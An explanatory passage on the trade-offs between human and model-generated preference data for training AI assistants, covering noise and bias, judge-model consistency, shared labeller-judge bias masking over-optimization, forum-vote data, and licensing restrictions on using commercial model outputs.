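As a rule of thumb, human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias, according to the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book. Collecting votes from more people reduces the noise. Asking one model many times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues' judge model gave the same answer in 92% of its repeated votes on helpfulness, but this consistency doesn't show that its answers were right.

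A bias shared by the labeller and the judge can also hide the damage it does. When Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 both to supply the training choices and to judge the results, win rates kept rising as they optimized harder, but with people in both roles, win rates rose and then fell. A team that relied on GPT-4 throughout would have concluded that it could safely keep training. That is a strong reason to keep people for evaluation even after a model has taken over the labelling. Companies do pay for evaluation by people. Arena, the business that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell evaluations.

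Human data can be biased too. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes did worse on Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness tests than they had before training. Forum users vote for comments that are funny or prominent as well as helpful ones, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. People following written guidelines, as at Open Assistant and NVIDIA, are a better source of preferences than people voting for their own reasons.

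There can also be a legal reason to use human labels. Wang and colleagues point out that the terms of many commercial models forbid customers from using the output to build competitors. A team can avoid this restriction by using an open model as the judge, as Banerjee and colleagues did. But it then trains its assistant towards the replies that model rates highly, whereas Open Assistant's volunteers could write their own guidelines and rank by them.
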